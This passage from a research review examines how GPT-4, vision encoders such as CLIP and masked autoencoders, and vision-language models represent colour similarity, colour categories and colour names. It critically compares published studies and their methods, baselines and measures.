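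This change preserves the order of the distances, so the Spearman correlation stays at 0.71, but the matching rate could still change. If people and CIELAB ordered all the distances identically, the correct pairing would have the smallest total mismatch on either scale. With a correlation of 0.71 they often disagree, and the scale determines which disagreements add most to the mismatch. Part of CIELAB's failure could therefore come from the shape of its scale rather than the arrangement of its colours.

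A more demanding baseline would have a few adjustable parameters, such as a weight for each axis and the amount of curvature. One could fit it to human ratings of some of the colours and then align the rest. If it matched most of them, coordinates and a well-chosen formula would be enough to explain GPT-4's result. GPT-4 would still have the right geometry, because such a formula would itself describe human colour similarity well. But the origin of that geometry would be unclear, since a model could learn the formula from writing about colour science without relying on how people use colour words every day.

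Kawakita and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Vision with colour patches. Its judgments again aligned closely with those of typical viewers, though its matching rate was slightly lower than with hex codes. GPT-4's success therefore does not depend on having the coordinates written out. But because GPT-4 Vision takes images as input, this result cannot show what a model can learn from text alone.

### Colour codes and their meanings

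Ratings of how well colours fit concepts provide separate evidence about what GPT-4 has learned about hex codes. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4's ratings of how strongly each of 71 colours is associated with each of 70 concepts with ratings from 720 students, who had seen the colours as squares on a screen. The concepts range from "carrot" and "lion" to "justice" and "beside".

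GPT-4's ratings of the 71 colours for each concept correlated with the average human ratings at 0.71, averaged over concepts. The correlation was 0.70 when the prompt first listed all the colours, and 0.73 when GPT-4's ratings were averaged over ten answers per question. Ratings from two halves of the human participants correlated at 0.93, so GPT-4 was clearly less accurate than another group of people would have been.

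The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts. GPT-4 did better on concepts that people associate strongly with a few colours. Once Mukherjee and colleagues took this into account, whether a concept was abstract or concrete made no detectable difference. People associate the abstract concept "love" with fairly specific colours and the concrete concept "bird" with many.

A rule for the distance between two codes cannot produce these ratings, because it contains no information about carrots or love. GPT-4 must have learned what at least some regions of the code space mean. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a plausible source in web pages and vector graphics, which contain colour codes alongside text about what they show. A page about lemons, for example, might repeat the code for a particular yellow many times. Web text therefore includes something like labelled colour samples, so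 training on text alone is a less strict condition than it sounds.

The evidence concerns associations, not distances between colours. GPT-4 could have turned each hex code into the nearest colour word and rated the word, in which case its ratings would reflect little of the difference between shades with the same name. In an earlier version of the study, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) describe hex codes as "a coarse proxy" for colours that people see. When the 2026 study used colour patches with GPT-4V, the average correlation was 0.76, not significantly better than the best result with hex codes.

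### Predicting other people's answers

The prompts in both similarity studies begin by telling the model that people described pairs of colours. This encourages the model to predict human ratings, which GPT-4 may be able to do without organising its own representations of colour as people do. Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants show how this can happen, since they arranged colour names in a circle that they could not see in the colours themselves.

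Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results what GPT-4's internal representations are like. They wanted to compare its embeddings directly, but OpenAI did not make them available. Singh and Chopra's work on smaller models suggests that ratings are a poor guide to the embeddings in any one layer, since the match with human judgments varied between layers.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so its matching rate is limited evidence of what a model can learn from text. GPT-3.5, the closest to a text-only model in the comparison, matched 11 colours. The equal gains across the senses don't settle whether images account for GPT-4's additional matches, because those gains are differences in correlation. Training on images could have improved the finer distinctions between neighbouring colours, which affect the matching rate much more than the correlation.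 GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in size and text data, among other things, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images.

Published research may also have helped GPT-4, which could have encountered Ekman's ratings, in print since 1954. But GPT-4 can predict sensory judgments it has not memorised. Marjieh and colleagues had new human data for pitch and consonants, and GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.92 on pitch. GPT-4 is also unlikely to have memorised the ratings of the 93 colours, because Kawakita and colleagues first described them in a 2023 preprint and tested a version of GPT-4 from March of that year. It is much harder to rule out that GPT-4 drew on general accounts of hue circles and colour-difference formulas, which are common in textbooks and on the web.

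The participants came from an English-speaking region, and GPT-4's training text was presumably mostly English. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that this shared language and culture may have contributed to the close alignment.

Repeating the 93-colour experiment with colour names would address the hex-code objection most directly, but no one appears to have published such a repetition, or one with a model from 2025 or 2026. Each colour would need a distinct description, because a model cannot distinguish two colours given the same name. In the 14-colour study, the two reds at the end of the spectrum both became "red". The descriptions should preferably come from people who wrote them while looking at the colours, rather than from a list of names that also gives the codes.

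## Colour similarity inside vision encoders

A vision encoder has an advantage over a text-only model because the RGB values it receives already form a rough colour space. But training can remove this advantage. An encoder trained to recognise cars of every colour can improve at this by giving a red car and a blue car similar embeddings, and the task does not require red to be closer to orange than to green.

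### Grouping images by colour

Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, tested three networks. The first was a ResNet, which scans an image with small filters, and the second was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Both had learned to recognise objects. The third had learned style transfer, or repainting one image in the style of another. For comparison, they wrote a much simpler algorithm that describes an image with 48 numbers. It uses wavelets, which are fixed mathematical filters that respond to patterns of different sizes in each colour channel.

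The study used three sets of images: 1,000 with stripes in two random colours, 1,000 that each averaged the top 100 Google Image results for a common English word, and 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. For each method, the researchers sorted the images into about ten groups with similar embeddings. They then placed each image at the average of its pixels' coordinates in JzAzBz, a colour space designed, like CIELAB, to make distances track perceived differences. Around each group, they drew the smallest convex region that contained all its images. The score is the share of images that lie in only one group's region, so it is 1 when no image falls inside another group's region.

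| Method | Stripes | Averaged search results | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet algorithm | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| ResNet | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Vision transformer | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Style-transfer network | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Random grouping | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Nadler and colleagues conclude that the networks grouped images no better than a method that cannot detect colour. Their best evidence is a second measure, the average similarity of colours within each group. On this measure, all three networks fell within the range of random groupings for the averaged search results, and a version of the wavelet algorithm given only greyscale images did about as well.

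The scores in the table are not as bad. On the stripes, the vision transformer scores 0.41, nearly four times the random level, and the ResNet scores 0.22, twice that level. The paper describes the style-transfer network as no better than chance on the search results, but this doesn't fit the network's reported score of 0.48. The scoring method also favours models that respond to average colour. An image with red and green stripes has a yellowish average that appears in neither stripe, so a network that registers the two colours separately may group the image sensibly and still lose points.

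An embedding can group photographs poorly by colour and still contain information about colour. A network trained on objects will group photographs mainly by shape and texture, which can obscure differences in colour. Plain blocks of a single colour are a better test because nothing else varies. Nadler and colleagues correlated the similarity of the blocks' embeddings with the similarity of their colours in JzAzBz. The Spearman coefficient was 0.95 for the wavelet algorithm, 0.75 for the style-transfer network, 0.50 for the ResNet and 0.42 for the vision transformer. All three networks therefore preserved some colour structure, but the ResNet and the vision transformer preserved much less than the wavelet algorithm, which is a simple set of filters. The ResNet placed red, green and blue too close together, and green and yellow too far apart.

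The wavelet algorithm's lead did not depend on the colour space it worked in. With RGB input, it still scored 0.76 on the stripes and 0.84 on the search results.

### A survey with selected pairs

Nadler and colleagues also compared the networks with people. They showed 100 participants two blocks at a time, each made of two coloured tiles, and asked which block had the more similar tiles. Each of the 200 comparisons received about 12 answers. The first column of results gives the share of comparisons in which a method agreed with the majority, where guessing would give 50%.

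| Method | All 200 | 96 with only disputed pairs | 104 with at least one undisputed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet algorithm | 71.0% | 66.6% | 76.9% |
| Style-transfer network | 66.0% | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| ResNet | 56.5% | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| Vision transformer | 46.5% | 38.5% | 53.8% |

The other two columns matter because the colours were not a random sample. Nadler and colleagues chose 140 of the 200 tile pairs because the wavelet algorithm and the ResNet strongly disagreed about them. When two methods disagree and one is usually right, the other must usually be wrong, so this selection nearly guaranteed that the ResNet would score below 50% on these pairs. When a comparison included at least one undisputed pair, the ResNet came within six points of the wavelet algorithm. It would presumably have scored higher than 56.5% on randomly chosen colours.

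The survey was also hard for every method. Distance in JzAzBz, a space calibrated on human judgments, agreed with the majority only 73% of the time. Even so, some of the ResNet's errors were striking. For example, it treated light brown and purple as more similar than light green and light yellow, while people consistently chose the green and yellow. The survey's difficulty explains less of the vision transformer's poor performance, because the selection did not target that model and it was close to chance even in the easier comparisons.

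### Colour categories without words

People also divide colours into categories, and a network could reproduce the categories without getting the distances right. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues looked for categories in a network trained to recognise objects in photographs but never given colour words (*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, 2022). They were responding to accounts that trace colour categories to communication. They point out that these accounts do not explain why preverbal infants and various animals seem to treat colours categorically.

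De Vries and colleagues trained the network's output to sort images into classes, each with colours from a narrow band of the hue circle, and then tested it on the hues between the bands. If the network represents hue as a smooth continuum, the border between two classes should fall about midway between their bands and move when the bands move. If it represents hue in categories, the borders should tend to stay at the same hues, and many of them did. When ten people did a similar task, matching a coloured disc to one of seven others, their borders fell in similar places.

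Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, asked how closely such categories match human colour names, and whether language improves the match. He used an odd-one-out task with coloured shapes on a grey background. He trained a linear classifier on a network's embeddings to find which of four images had a different colour. The training colours were random, so the classifier learned nothing about categories.

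Akbarinia then gave the classifier an odd-one-out problem with no correct answer. Two of the four images had the colour of the Munsell chip being tested, and the other two had typical colours from different categories, such as blue and green. If the classifier picked the green image as the odd one out, the chip counted as closer to blue. Akbarinia repeated this for all 28 pairs of eight colour categories and for 2,904 shapes, in two arrangements, for a total of 162,624 trials per chip. He compared the resulting categories with how people had named 209 chips in two earlier studies.

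| Method | Chips in the human category |
|---|---|
| CLIP, choosing among colour words | up to 95% |
| CLIP, image encoder only | up to 89% |
| Object-recognition networks | up to 76% |
| Nearest typical colour in RGB | 68% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

Akbarinia concludes that vision alone accounts for about 80% of human colour categories and language for most of the rest. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match images with captions, and its image encoder does well even when the test involves no words. Akbarinia therefore infers that language has its effect during training.

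The 80% is less impressive next to the RGB baseline. Assigning each chip to the nearest typical colour from pixel values alone gives 68%, which matches the object-recognition ResNet and is only 8 points below the best network of that kind. Akbarinia replies that the baseline's accuracy falls to a third when only confident assignments count, while the networks' accuracy hardly changes. But the two kinds of confidence are hard to compare. A network's confidence presumably reflects how consistently it answers over thousands of shapes, whereas a distance in RGB does not vary and has to be converted into a confidence in some other way.

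The effect of language is uncertain too, because CLIP also learned from a different and much larger collection of images. Akbarinia's second experiment suggests how much such differences in training could matter. It covered 24 networks with the same ResNet design, each trained for a different visual task on the same 4 million images, mostly of indoor scenes. The best reached 82% without any language, nearly halfway between the object-recognition networks (76%) and CLIP's image encoder (89%).

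In a conference poster, *Alignment and Refinement*, Gokan and Shapiro (2026) compared 21 networks, some trained on images alone and others on images and language. They measured how sharply each layer distinguished neighbouring hues and inferred categories from the results. They conclude that language created no new categories but strengthened minor distinctions that the image-only networks also made. This fits Akbarinia's view that language refines categories that originate in vision, though the poster's abstract gives no effect sizes.

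### The visual task

The 24 networks differ in little besides their training task, so they give clearer evidence about its effect. Their accuracy ranged from 16%, barely above guessing, to 82%. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes, or to divide an image into meaningful parts, had the most human-like categories. Those trained on three-dimensional tasks, such as estimating depth, came next. Networks trained on what Akbarinia calls 2D tasks came last. These tasks include finding edges in the flat image, removing noise, and autoencoding (compressing an image and then reconstructing it).

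The failure of autoencoding is surprising, because a network can't reconstruct a picture without encoding its colours. The RGB baseline reaches 68% from pixel values alone. The autoencoder must therefore store colour in a form that lets a decoder rebuild the image but leads a linear classifier to group colours in unfamiliar ways.

Akbarinia also correlated the networks' full patterns of wins and losses, before the final step that assigns each chip to the category that wins most often. For most tasks the patterns correlated fairly well (0.65) even where the winning categories differed, so a small shift in an underlying continuum can change many category labels. The exceptions were the networks trained on 2D tasks, whose underlying patterns also differed from the others.

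### COLIBRI and eleven encoders

Igali and Shamoi compared eleven vision transformers with COLIBRI, a model of human colour categories in which a colour can belong partly to several categories. Shamoi and others fitted COLIBRI to a colour-naming survey of 2,496 people. The model converts a colour from RGB to hue, saturation and intensity, then rates how far it belongs to each of nine hues, four saturation levels and three intensity levels. Combining the nine hues with the three highest saturation levels and the three intensity levels gives 81 categories, and black, white and three greys bring the total to 86.

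A colour's membership in a combined category is the product of its ratings for that category's hue, saturation and intensity. For example, a hypothetical greenish blue might be 0.7 blue and 0.3 green, belong fully to one saturation level, and be 0.6 medium and 0.4 light in intensity. Its memberships would be 0.42 in medium blue, 0.28 in light blue, 0.18 in medium green, 0.12 in light green and 0 in the other 82 categories. The COLIBRI distance between two colours is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists of 86 memberships. A bluish green that was 0.3 blue and 0.7 green, with the same saturation and intensity ratings, would be 0.28 from the first colour.

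Two colours that share no category are at the maximum distance of 1. If only neighbouring categories overlap, as is usual in models of this kind, most pairs will be at this distance. A light green would then be as far from a dark green as from a dark red. COLIBRI therefore provides detailed information about similar colours but very little about dissimilar ones. A high correlation with it is evidence that an encoder keeps similar colours together, which is more like clustering than distance correspondence.

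Igali and Shamoi correlated the distances between the chips' embeddings with the COLIBRI distances, then calculated the partial correlation controlling for CIELAB colour difference. They did this for the flat patches and for the shaded spheres, which look more like the photographs the encoders had learned from. CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP learned from images and captions, and ViT from labelled images. DINOv2 learned by self-distillation, and masked autoencoders (MAE) learned by reconstructing hidden parts of an image.

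| Encoder | COLIBRI, patches | COLIBRI, spheres | Beyond CIELAB, patches | Beyond CIELAB, spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | 0.665 | 0.673 | 0.401 | 0.467 |
| MAE-base | 0.661 | 0.667 | 0.384 | 0.455 |
| DINOv2-base | 0.524 | 0.576 | 0.298 | 0.248 |
| CLIP-base | 0.400 | 0.563 | 0.236 | 0.207 |
| ViT-base | 0.571 | 0.560 | 0.289 | 0.237 |
| DINOv2-large | 0.444 | 0.548 | 0.171 | 0.227 |
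| SigLIP-2-large | 0.499 | 0.543 | 0.245 | 0.277 |
| CLIP-large | 0.394 | 0.533 | 0.213 | 0.193 |
| SigLIP-large | 0.506 | 0.476 | 0.264 | 0.171 |
| ViT-large | 0.510 | 0.457 | 0.169 | 0.163 |
| OpenCLIP-large | 0.352 | 0.444 | 0.163 | −0.027 |

The two masked autoencoders score highest in every column. On the spheres, the better one reached 0.67 against 0.58 for the best other encoder, and 0.47 against 0.28 beyond CIELAB. Their 95% intervals, which Igali and Shamoi calculated by resampling the chips, do not overlap with any other encoder's. The lead is similar at both network sizes, so it's unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

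The order of the other nine is much less stable. CLIP-base rose from ninth place on the patches to fourth on the spheres. Igali and Shamoi write that the caption-trained encoders as a group improved markedly with shading, but SigLIP-large got slightly worse. OpenCLIP-large had no agreement with COLIBRI on the spheres beyond what CIELAB explains.

The encoders differed little on two other measures: how compactly each COLIBRI category sits in the embedding space, and how well automatic clustering of the embeddings recovered the categories. The adjusted Rand index for the clustering ranged only from 0.27 to 0.36. The masked autoencoders had fairly loose clusters, so their advantage lies in the gradations between colours. These tests are rather weak because the 330 chips represent only 50 of the 86 categories, and some of those have very few chips.

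### Agreement beyond CIELAB

Igali and Shamoi interpret the partial correlation as agreement with the way people organise colours, beyond ordinary colour distance. However, COLIBRI takes only the names and boundaries of its categories from people. It places each colour by hue, saturation and intensity, which simple formulas compute from pixel values. A network that reconstructs pixels has to preserve the same values, so it could resemble COLIBRI in ways that CIELAB does not, without containing anything about human categories. This alternative explanation is an inference from how COLIBRI works, and no one appears to have tested it.

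Intensity is one example of how the two spaces can differ. It is usually calculated as the average of the red, green and blue values. The purest red, green and blue on a screen each have one value at 255 and two at 0, so all three have an intensity of 85. Their lightness in CIELAB is about 53, 88 and 32, which reflects how much lighter green looks than blue. An encoder whose embeddings followed the raw pixel values would match COLIBRI here but not CIELAB, so the partial correlation would suggest human-like structure when the encoder had only failed to learn how people perceive lightness.

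The changes within the networks lend this some support. Igali and Shamoi recalculated the correlation with COLIBRI at every layer, using the average embedding of all patches. In the caption-trained encoders, agreement was high at the input embedding and declined steadily. DINOv2 showed a similar decline, ViT-large dropped sharply in the middle and stayed low, and ViT-base dropped and partly recovered. Only the masked autoencoders kept their agreement up to the output. In a vision transformer, the input embedding is little more than a weighted sum of the pixels in a patch. If agreement is already high there, much of it comes from the pixels, and the encoders differ mainly in how much of it they lose in later layers.

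The explanation could be tested by repeating the partial correlation while controlling for distance in RGB, or in hue, saturation and intensity, as well as in CIELAB. Another test would adapt the method Kay and Regier used on the naming surveys and rotate COLIBRI's hue boundaries by a random angle. If the masked autoencoders agreed just as well with the rotated boundaries, the position of the human categories could not explain their lead. Igali and Shamoi suggest a related explanation, that reconstruction preserves colour because colour is a low-level detail. They treat this as how the encoder acquires human-like structure, but the score may measure only that colour has been preserved.

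### Objects and backgrounds

Unlike a patch or a sphere, most photographs have several surface colours. Igali and Shamoi also used nearly 8,000 small photographs in which annotators had named the colours of the main object and the background. They trained one linear probe to recover the object's colour and another to recover the background's, then subtracted the background probe's accuracy from the object probe's.

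Caption-trained encoders recovered the object's colour better than the background's by 12 to 14 percentage points, the largest difference. The difference was 7 to 11 points for encoders trained on labels or by self-distillation, and 2 and 0 points for the masked autoencoders. Of all the encoders, the caption-trained ones recovered the object's colour best, and the masked autoencoders recovered the background's best. The caption-trained result makes sense because captions are more likely to mention a red bus than the grey road beneath it.

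The way Igali and Shamoi extracted the embeddings may have contributed to the result for photographs. For the masked autoencoders, they averaged the embeddings of all the patches, which gives every part of the image equal weight. An average over patches tends to favour large areas, and the background is often larger than the object. For the encoders trained on labels and captions, they used a single summary embedding trained to identify the picture's content. The layer comparison used the same averaging for all eleven encoders, so the masked autoencoders' lead on the chips does not depend on this difference.

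Neither tendency is obviously better for a comparison with people, because someone looking at the photograph could report both colours. The result mainly explains why a uniform patch works well for a masked autoencoder, which represents colour over the whole image, and why a sphere against a background reveals more about colour in some of the encoders that focus on objects.

### CLIP or masked autoencoders

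According to Igali and Shamoi, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human judgments of colour similarity in a 2025 preprint, using both RSA and unsupervised alignment. Their results suggested that CLIP reproduces the fine detail of human colour similarity most closely. In Igali and Shamoi's own test on the spheres, however, CLIP's two versions came fourth and eighth of eleven, well behind the masked autoencoders.

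The two studies differ most in the reference they compare models against. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used people's similarity judgments, which both studies are meant to explain. The other study used COLIBRI, a formula fitted to colour names, and most COLIBRI distances are probably tied at the maximum. CLIP might do better on the comparisons that COLIBRI leaves out, such as whether red is closer to purple than to green.

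The studies also used different measures of match. Unsupervised alignment tests whether individual colours can be matched correctly, while Igali and Shamoi's main score is a correlation. These measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders, as they did for CIELAB and GPT-3.5 in Kawakita and colleagues' test with 93 colours. A masked autoencoder could likewise have a higher correlation than CLIP but a lower matching rate.

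Caption-trained models also did better in the object study by Takahashi, Oizumi and colleagues, where the models that matched humans no better than chance included networks trained, much like masked autoencoders, to fill in masked images. But knowing the names of things should help more in telling 1,854 objects apart than in judging shades of colour, so the ranking may not carry over.

The correlation also depends on the stimuli. CLIP-base's correlation with COLIBRI rose from 0.40 to 0.56 when shaded spheres replaced flat patches, a larger change than most of the gaps between encoders. A study that used only one kind of image could rank the encoders differently for that reason alone.

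The model rankings may not conflict. Igali and Shamoi do not say whether the sixteen networks included a masked autoencoder. If none was included, CLIP could have come first among those sixteen and still rank below a masked autoencoder in a joint test.

Akbarinia's results favour CLIP, and his autoencoder was among the networks that failed to produce human colour categories. However, it differed considerably from a masked autoencoder. It had a ResNet design, was trained on indoor scenes and reconstructed images with nothing hidden, so it could succeed by copying its input. A masked autoencoder has to infer the missing patches, which may require some knowledge of surfaces and objects. Akbarinia also trained a classifier on the embeddings, and a classifier can give more weight to directions that hardly affect the distances Igali and Shamoi measured.

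The evidence for CLIP comes from human judgments and colour names, while the evidence for masked autoencoders comes from a formula that starts from the same coordinates as the pixels they reconstruct. CLIP therefore has the better claim to human-like colour similarity for now, but only narrowly, since its evidence comes partly from a preprint and partly from a test of eight categories. Comparing all eleven encoders and raw RGB distance against the ratings of the 93 colours would test both claims on the same data.

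## Colour in models trained on both images and text

People will probably write "green car" in the caption whether the car in their photo is lime green or emerald. Training a model to match images with captions could therefore give the two greens similar embeddings. It could also separate a yellowish green from a greenish yellow, because people tend to name them differently. If so, colours that share a name should lie closer together in the model than they look to people, and colours with different names should lie further apart. Psychologists have long looked for the same pattern in human vision, where they call it categorical perception.

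Training on language might instead teach a model which word goes with which colour without changing the distances between colours. A model could name colours well in either case, so naming tests alone cannot show whether those distances changed.

### A ring of 100 hues

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examines three open models: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In each, a vision encoder turns an image into 256 embeddings, which a language model receives together with the user's question.

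The researchers drew a square in each of 100 hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel of HSV, a system that describes a pixel by hue, saturation and value (roughly, brightness). For each hue h, they averaged the relevant embeddings to get μ(h), subtracted the overall average μ, and scaled the result to a length of 1:

v(h) = (μ(h) − μ) / ‖μ(h) − μ‖.

The subtraction removes whatever the images have in common, such as the square itself. The similarity of two hues is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

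The vectors form a closed ring in a three-dimensional map, but the hues called "green" cluster tightly. Savietto and colleagues call this "semantic warping" and attribute it to the language model's vocabulary, which covers a continuous range of hues with a few words.

They also plotted how the similarity to a given hue changes with distance around the wheel. On a flat circle, it would fall steadily until the opposite hue. In the models, it fell for about the first 90 degrees and then rose again in ripples, so some distant hues were more similar to the given hue than nearer ones were. The ring must therefore bend through more than two dimensions.

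The three models laid out the colours in almost the same way. Their similarity matrices correlated at 0.93 for Qwen and InternVL, 0.94 for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.98 for InternVL and Gemma. Savietto and colleagues take this as a sign of a universal constraint that arises when a model maps continuous colours onto discrete words. But any models that place neighbouring hues close together will agree on many of the 4,950 colour pairs. All three also learned from language, so their agreement cannot show that language produced the layout.

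### Why the greens bunch together

Much of the bunching may come from the HSV colour wheel, because equal steps around it do not look equally large. For fully saturated screen colours, the standard conversion to CIELAB gives a colour difference of about 114 between red and yellow, which are 60 degrees apart, but only about 40 between greens at 90 and 150 degrees. A model that reproduced CIELAB perfectly would therefore also place the greens close together, even if it had learned no language.

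Savietto and colleagues compared the ring with an even HSV circle, not with CIELAB or human ratings, so it is unclear how much of the warping would remain against a perceptual reference. They measured the warping in the vision embeddings, before the language model had processed them, so the vocabulary could have shaped those embeddings only indirectly, through training. They leave open whether the vocabulary causes the warping.

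The same difficulty affects their test of whether the layout predicts a model's confidence. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares labelled with letters, then a single colour, and had to pick the square most similar to it. Confidence was the gap between the score the model gave its chosen letter and the average score of the other letters. Savietto and colleagues calculated how clearly the chosen colour stood out from the alternatives, first using the colour vectors and then distance on the HSV wheel.

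| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with confidence, colour vectors | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with confidence, HSV hue | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Choices predicted, colour vectors | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| Choices predicted, HSV hue | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

The vectors predict confidence clearly better than HSV distance does, but the two are about equally good at predicting which square the model chooses. Savietto and colleagues describe HSV distance as perceptual, though it is only loosely so. Using CIELAB instead might have reduced the difference in predicting confidence.

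### Swapping one colour for another

A correlation between the layout of colours in a model's embeddings and the model's answers doesn't show that the model uses the layout. Both depend on the pixels, so they could agree even if the answers came from another part of the embeddings. An intervention can test this by changing the colour vector while keeping the image and the question the same. If the answer changes in the predicted way, something in the altered direction must affect the answer.

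Savietto and colleagues intervened on six colours: red, green, blue, yellow, orange and purple. To change colour A into colour B, they replaced every image embedding e with

e′ = e − (e·v_A) v_A + (e·v_A) v_B.

The dot product e·v_A measures how far the embedding extends in the direction of colour A. If it extends 3 units in the direction of red, the formula removes those 3 units and adds 3 units in the direction of blue.

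One study tried 300 colour swaps on 60 photographs and counted a swap as a success when the model named the new colour. It compared vectors computed from averages, vectors from probes trained to detect each colour, and a version that kept only the main directions of variation among the probe vectors.

| Source of the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
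| Probes, main directions only | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

With the averages, Qwen described a red rose as blue. The vectors came from drawings that used a single shade of each colour, but they worked on photographs with natural lighting and many shades. This is good evidence that the models use these directions.

The probes detected colours in new images with at least 99.6% accuracy, but their vectors almost never changed Qwen's and Gemma's answers. A probe can succeed by finding any direction that separates, for example, red images from the rest, even if the model does not use that direction. The same caution applies to the linear probes in earlier sections.

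However, the intervention doesn't test the ring, because replacing red with blue could work equally well whether the hues between them were evenly spaced or bunched. To test the warping, one could swap neighbouring hues and check whether a step within the greens changes the model's answers less than a perceptually equal step elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues came closer to such a test by moving gradually across the colour surface of a text-only model.

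### When a word competes with a colour

Similar interventions are much less effective in CLIP when an image contains a written colour name. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in a different colour and have to name the ink. They rendered ten colour words in ten inks and had CLIP choose among ten sentences, each naming a different ink colour.

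When a colour word was printed in ink of a different colour, CLIP chose the right ink colour for about 20% of the images, and SigLIP-2 for 5–6%. When the sentences were about the written word instead of the ink, the models were right for 97.8% and 100% of the images respectively. With the letters scrambled into nonwords, CLIP named the ink colour correctly about 78% of the time. CLIP can therefore recognise the ink colour, but a legible colour word usually outweighs it.

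CLIP's image embeddings show the same imbalance. Adding words to plain coloured images made them much less similar to one another, while adding colour to grey words had a smaller effect. Shifting an embedding along a word direction reliably changed CLIP's preference, but shifting it along a colour direction worked far less well. Savietto and colleagues had more success with colour, probably in part because their photographs contained no colour words.

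Models that generate text also tend to name the word instead of the ink colour, though how often they do so depends heavily on how the question is phrased. Teker and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL named the ink correctly in 60% of the mismatched images when asked for the ink colour, but in only 31% when also told to ignore the word. With other phrasings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A low score therefore doesn't mean the model has failed to register the colour.

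### Greys, whites and colour neurons

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, found another weakness in CLIP, this time using images that contained no written words. They made 440,000 images of a simple shape on a plain background, using the eleven basic colours. CLIP then chose among sentences naming the colour of the shape or of the background. In the table, "neutral" means black, white or grey.

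| Image | Object correct | Background correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured object, coloured background | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| Neutral object, neutral background | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Coloured object, neutral background | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| Neutral object, coloured background | 0.15% | 99.95% |

CLIP usually distinguishes the object from the background when both are coloured or both are neutral. When only one of them is coloured, it chooses that colour whether the sentence is about the object or the background. A score of 0.15% is far below chance, so this preference is systematic. It may again arise because captions mention colours selectively, but Arias and colleagues did not test this. An experiment on a ring of hues would miss the problem because the ring contains no neutral colours.

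Arias and colleagues also looked at which images most strongly activated individual units in CLIP's image encoder. Some units responded to a colour, some to any written word, and some to one particular colour word. A smaller group responded to the same colour whether it appeared as ink, as background or as a written name. Previous studies had found units with such mixed responses in deep layers, but these appeared earlier in the network. Joint training can therefore link a colour with its written name inside the image encoder without necessarily moving that colour closer to others with the same name.

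### People and CLIP in Hues and Cues

Most naming tests use colour words, but people also associate colours with objects and emotions. In the board game Hues and Cues, players hear a clue and guess which of 480 colours it refers to. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2025) simplified the game to 34 words in their paper *Hues and Cues*. Six people each chose one colour per word, and the researchers took the five colours with the highest CLIP similarity to each word. They then tested whether the average positions of the two sets differed on a standard chromaticity diagram, which represents colour without brightness.

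CLIP differed from people on nine of 34 words (26%). For "egg", people chose the yellow of the yolk and CLIP chose whitish blues. For "apple", people chose red and CLIP chose green. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues argue that CLIP does worse on abstract words, citing "rage", "disgust" and "peace". By a rough count, CLIP differed from people on three of six abstract words and six of the other 28. This fits their argument, but CLIP matched people on "danger" and "feminism", and six words are too few to establish a pattern.

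The 26% probably understates the disagreement. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues counted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.003. With the usual threshold of 0.05, CLIP would differ from people on 15 words (44%). The test also had little power because it included only six people, so CLIP may also differ on some of the remaining words. The game shows that CLIP has learned many ordinary colour associations, but it provides little evidence about the distances between colours.

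### Colour names in generated text

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, asked models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to name each of the 330 Munsell chips in one word. The models agreed with people on 83–100% of the 111 chips with available human naming data, which are mostly clear examples of basic colours. On the full set, they agreed with two computational models of human naming on 64–83% of chips. Agreement was lower partly because the full set includes more of the less typical colours, and partly because the comparison was with formulas rather than human answers.

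The researchers then showed six models 957 colours and let them name each one freely, 100 times per colour. The six models had 21 terms in common, which made up 67.7% of their answers. These were the eleven basic colour terms and ten others, including peach, teal, lavender and maroon. The set is closer to the 20 categories that Lindsey and Brown found in American English than to the eleven basic categories, with which Gomez-Villa and colleagues contrast it.

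The models' greens covered a wider range of HSV hues than any other common colour, while their yellows and oranges covered narrow ranges. This resembles the bunching in the ring of hues, but again the measurement uses HSV. The greens may share a name because they look similar, so the pattern doesn't show that the name made them similar.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues separated language from vision more directly by comparing four sizes of InternVL with the same vision encoder but different language models. The share of answers from the common set was 73% with the smallest language model, 60% with the 8-billion-parameter version and 79% with the largest. "Brown" fell from 10% of answers with the smallest to 3% with the 8-billion-parameter version. The names a model produces therefore depend considerably on its language model, even when the visual input is the same, so they are poor evidence of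 how the encoder arranges colours.

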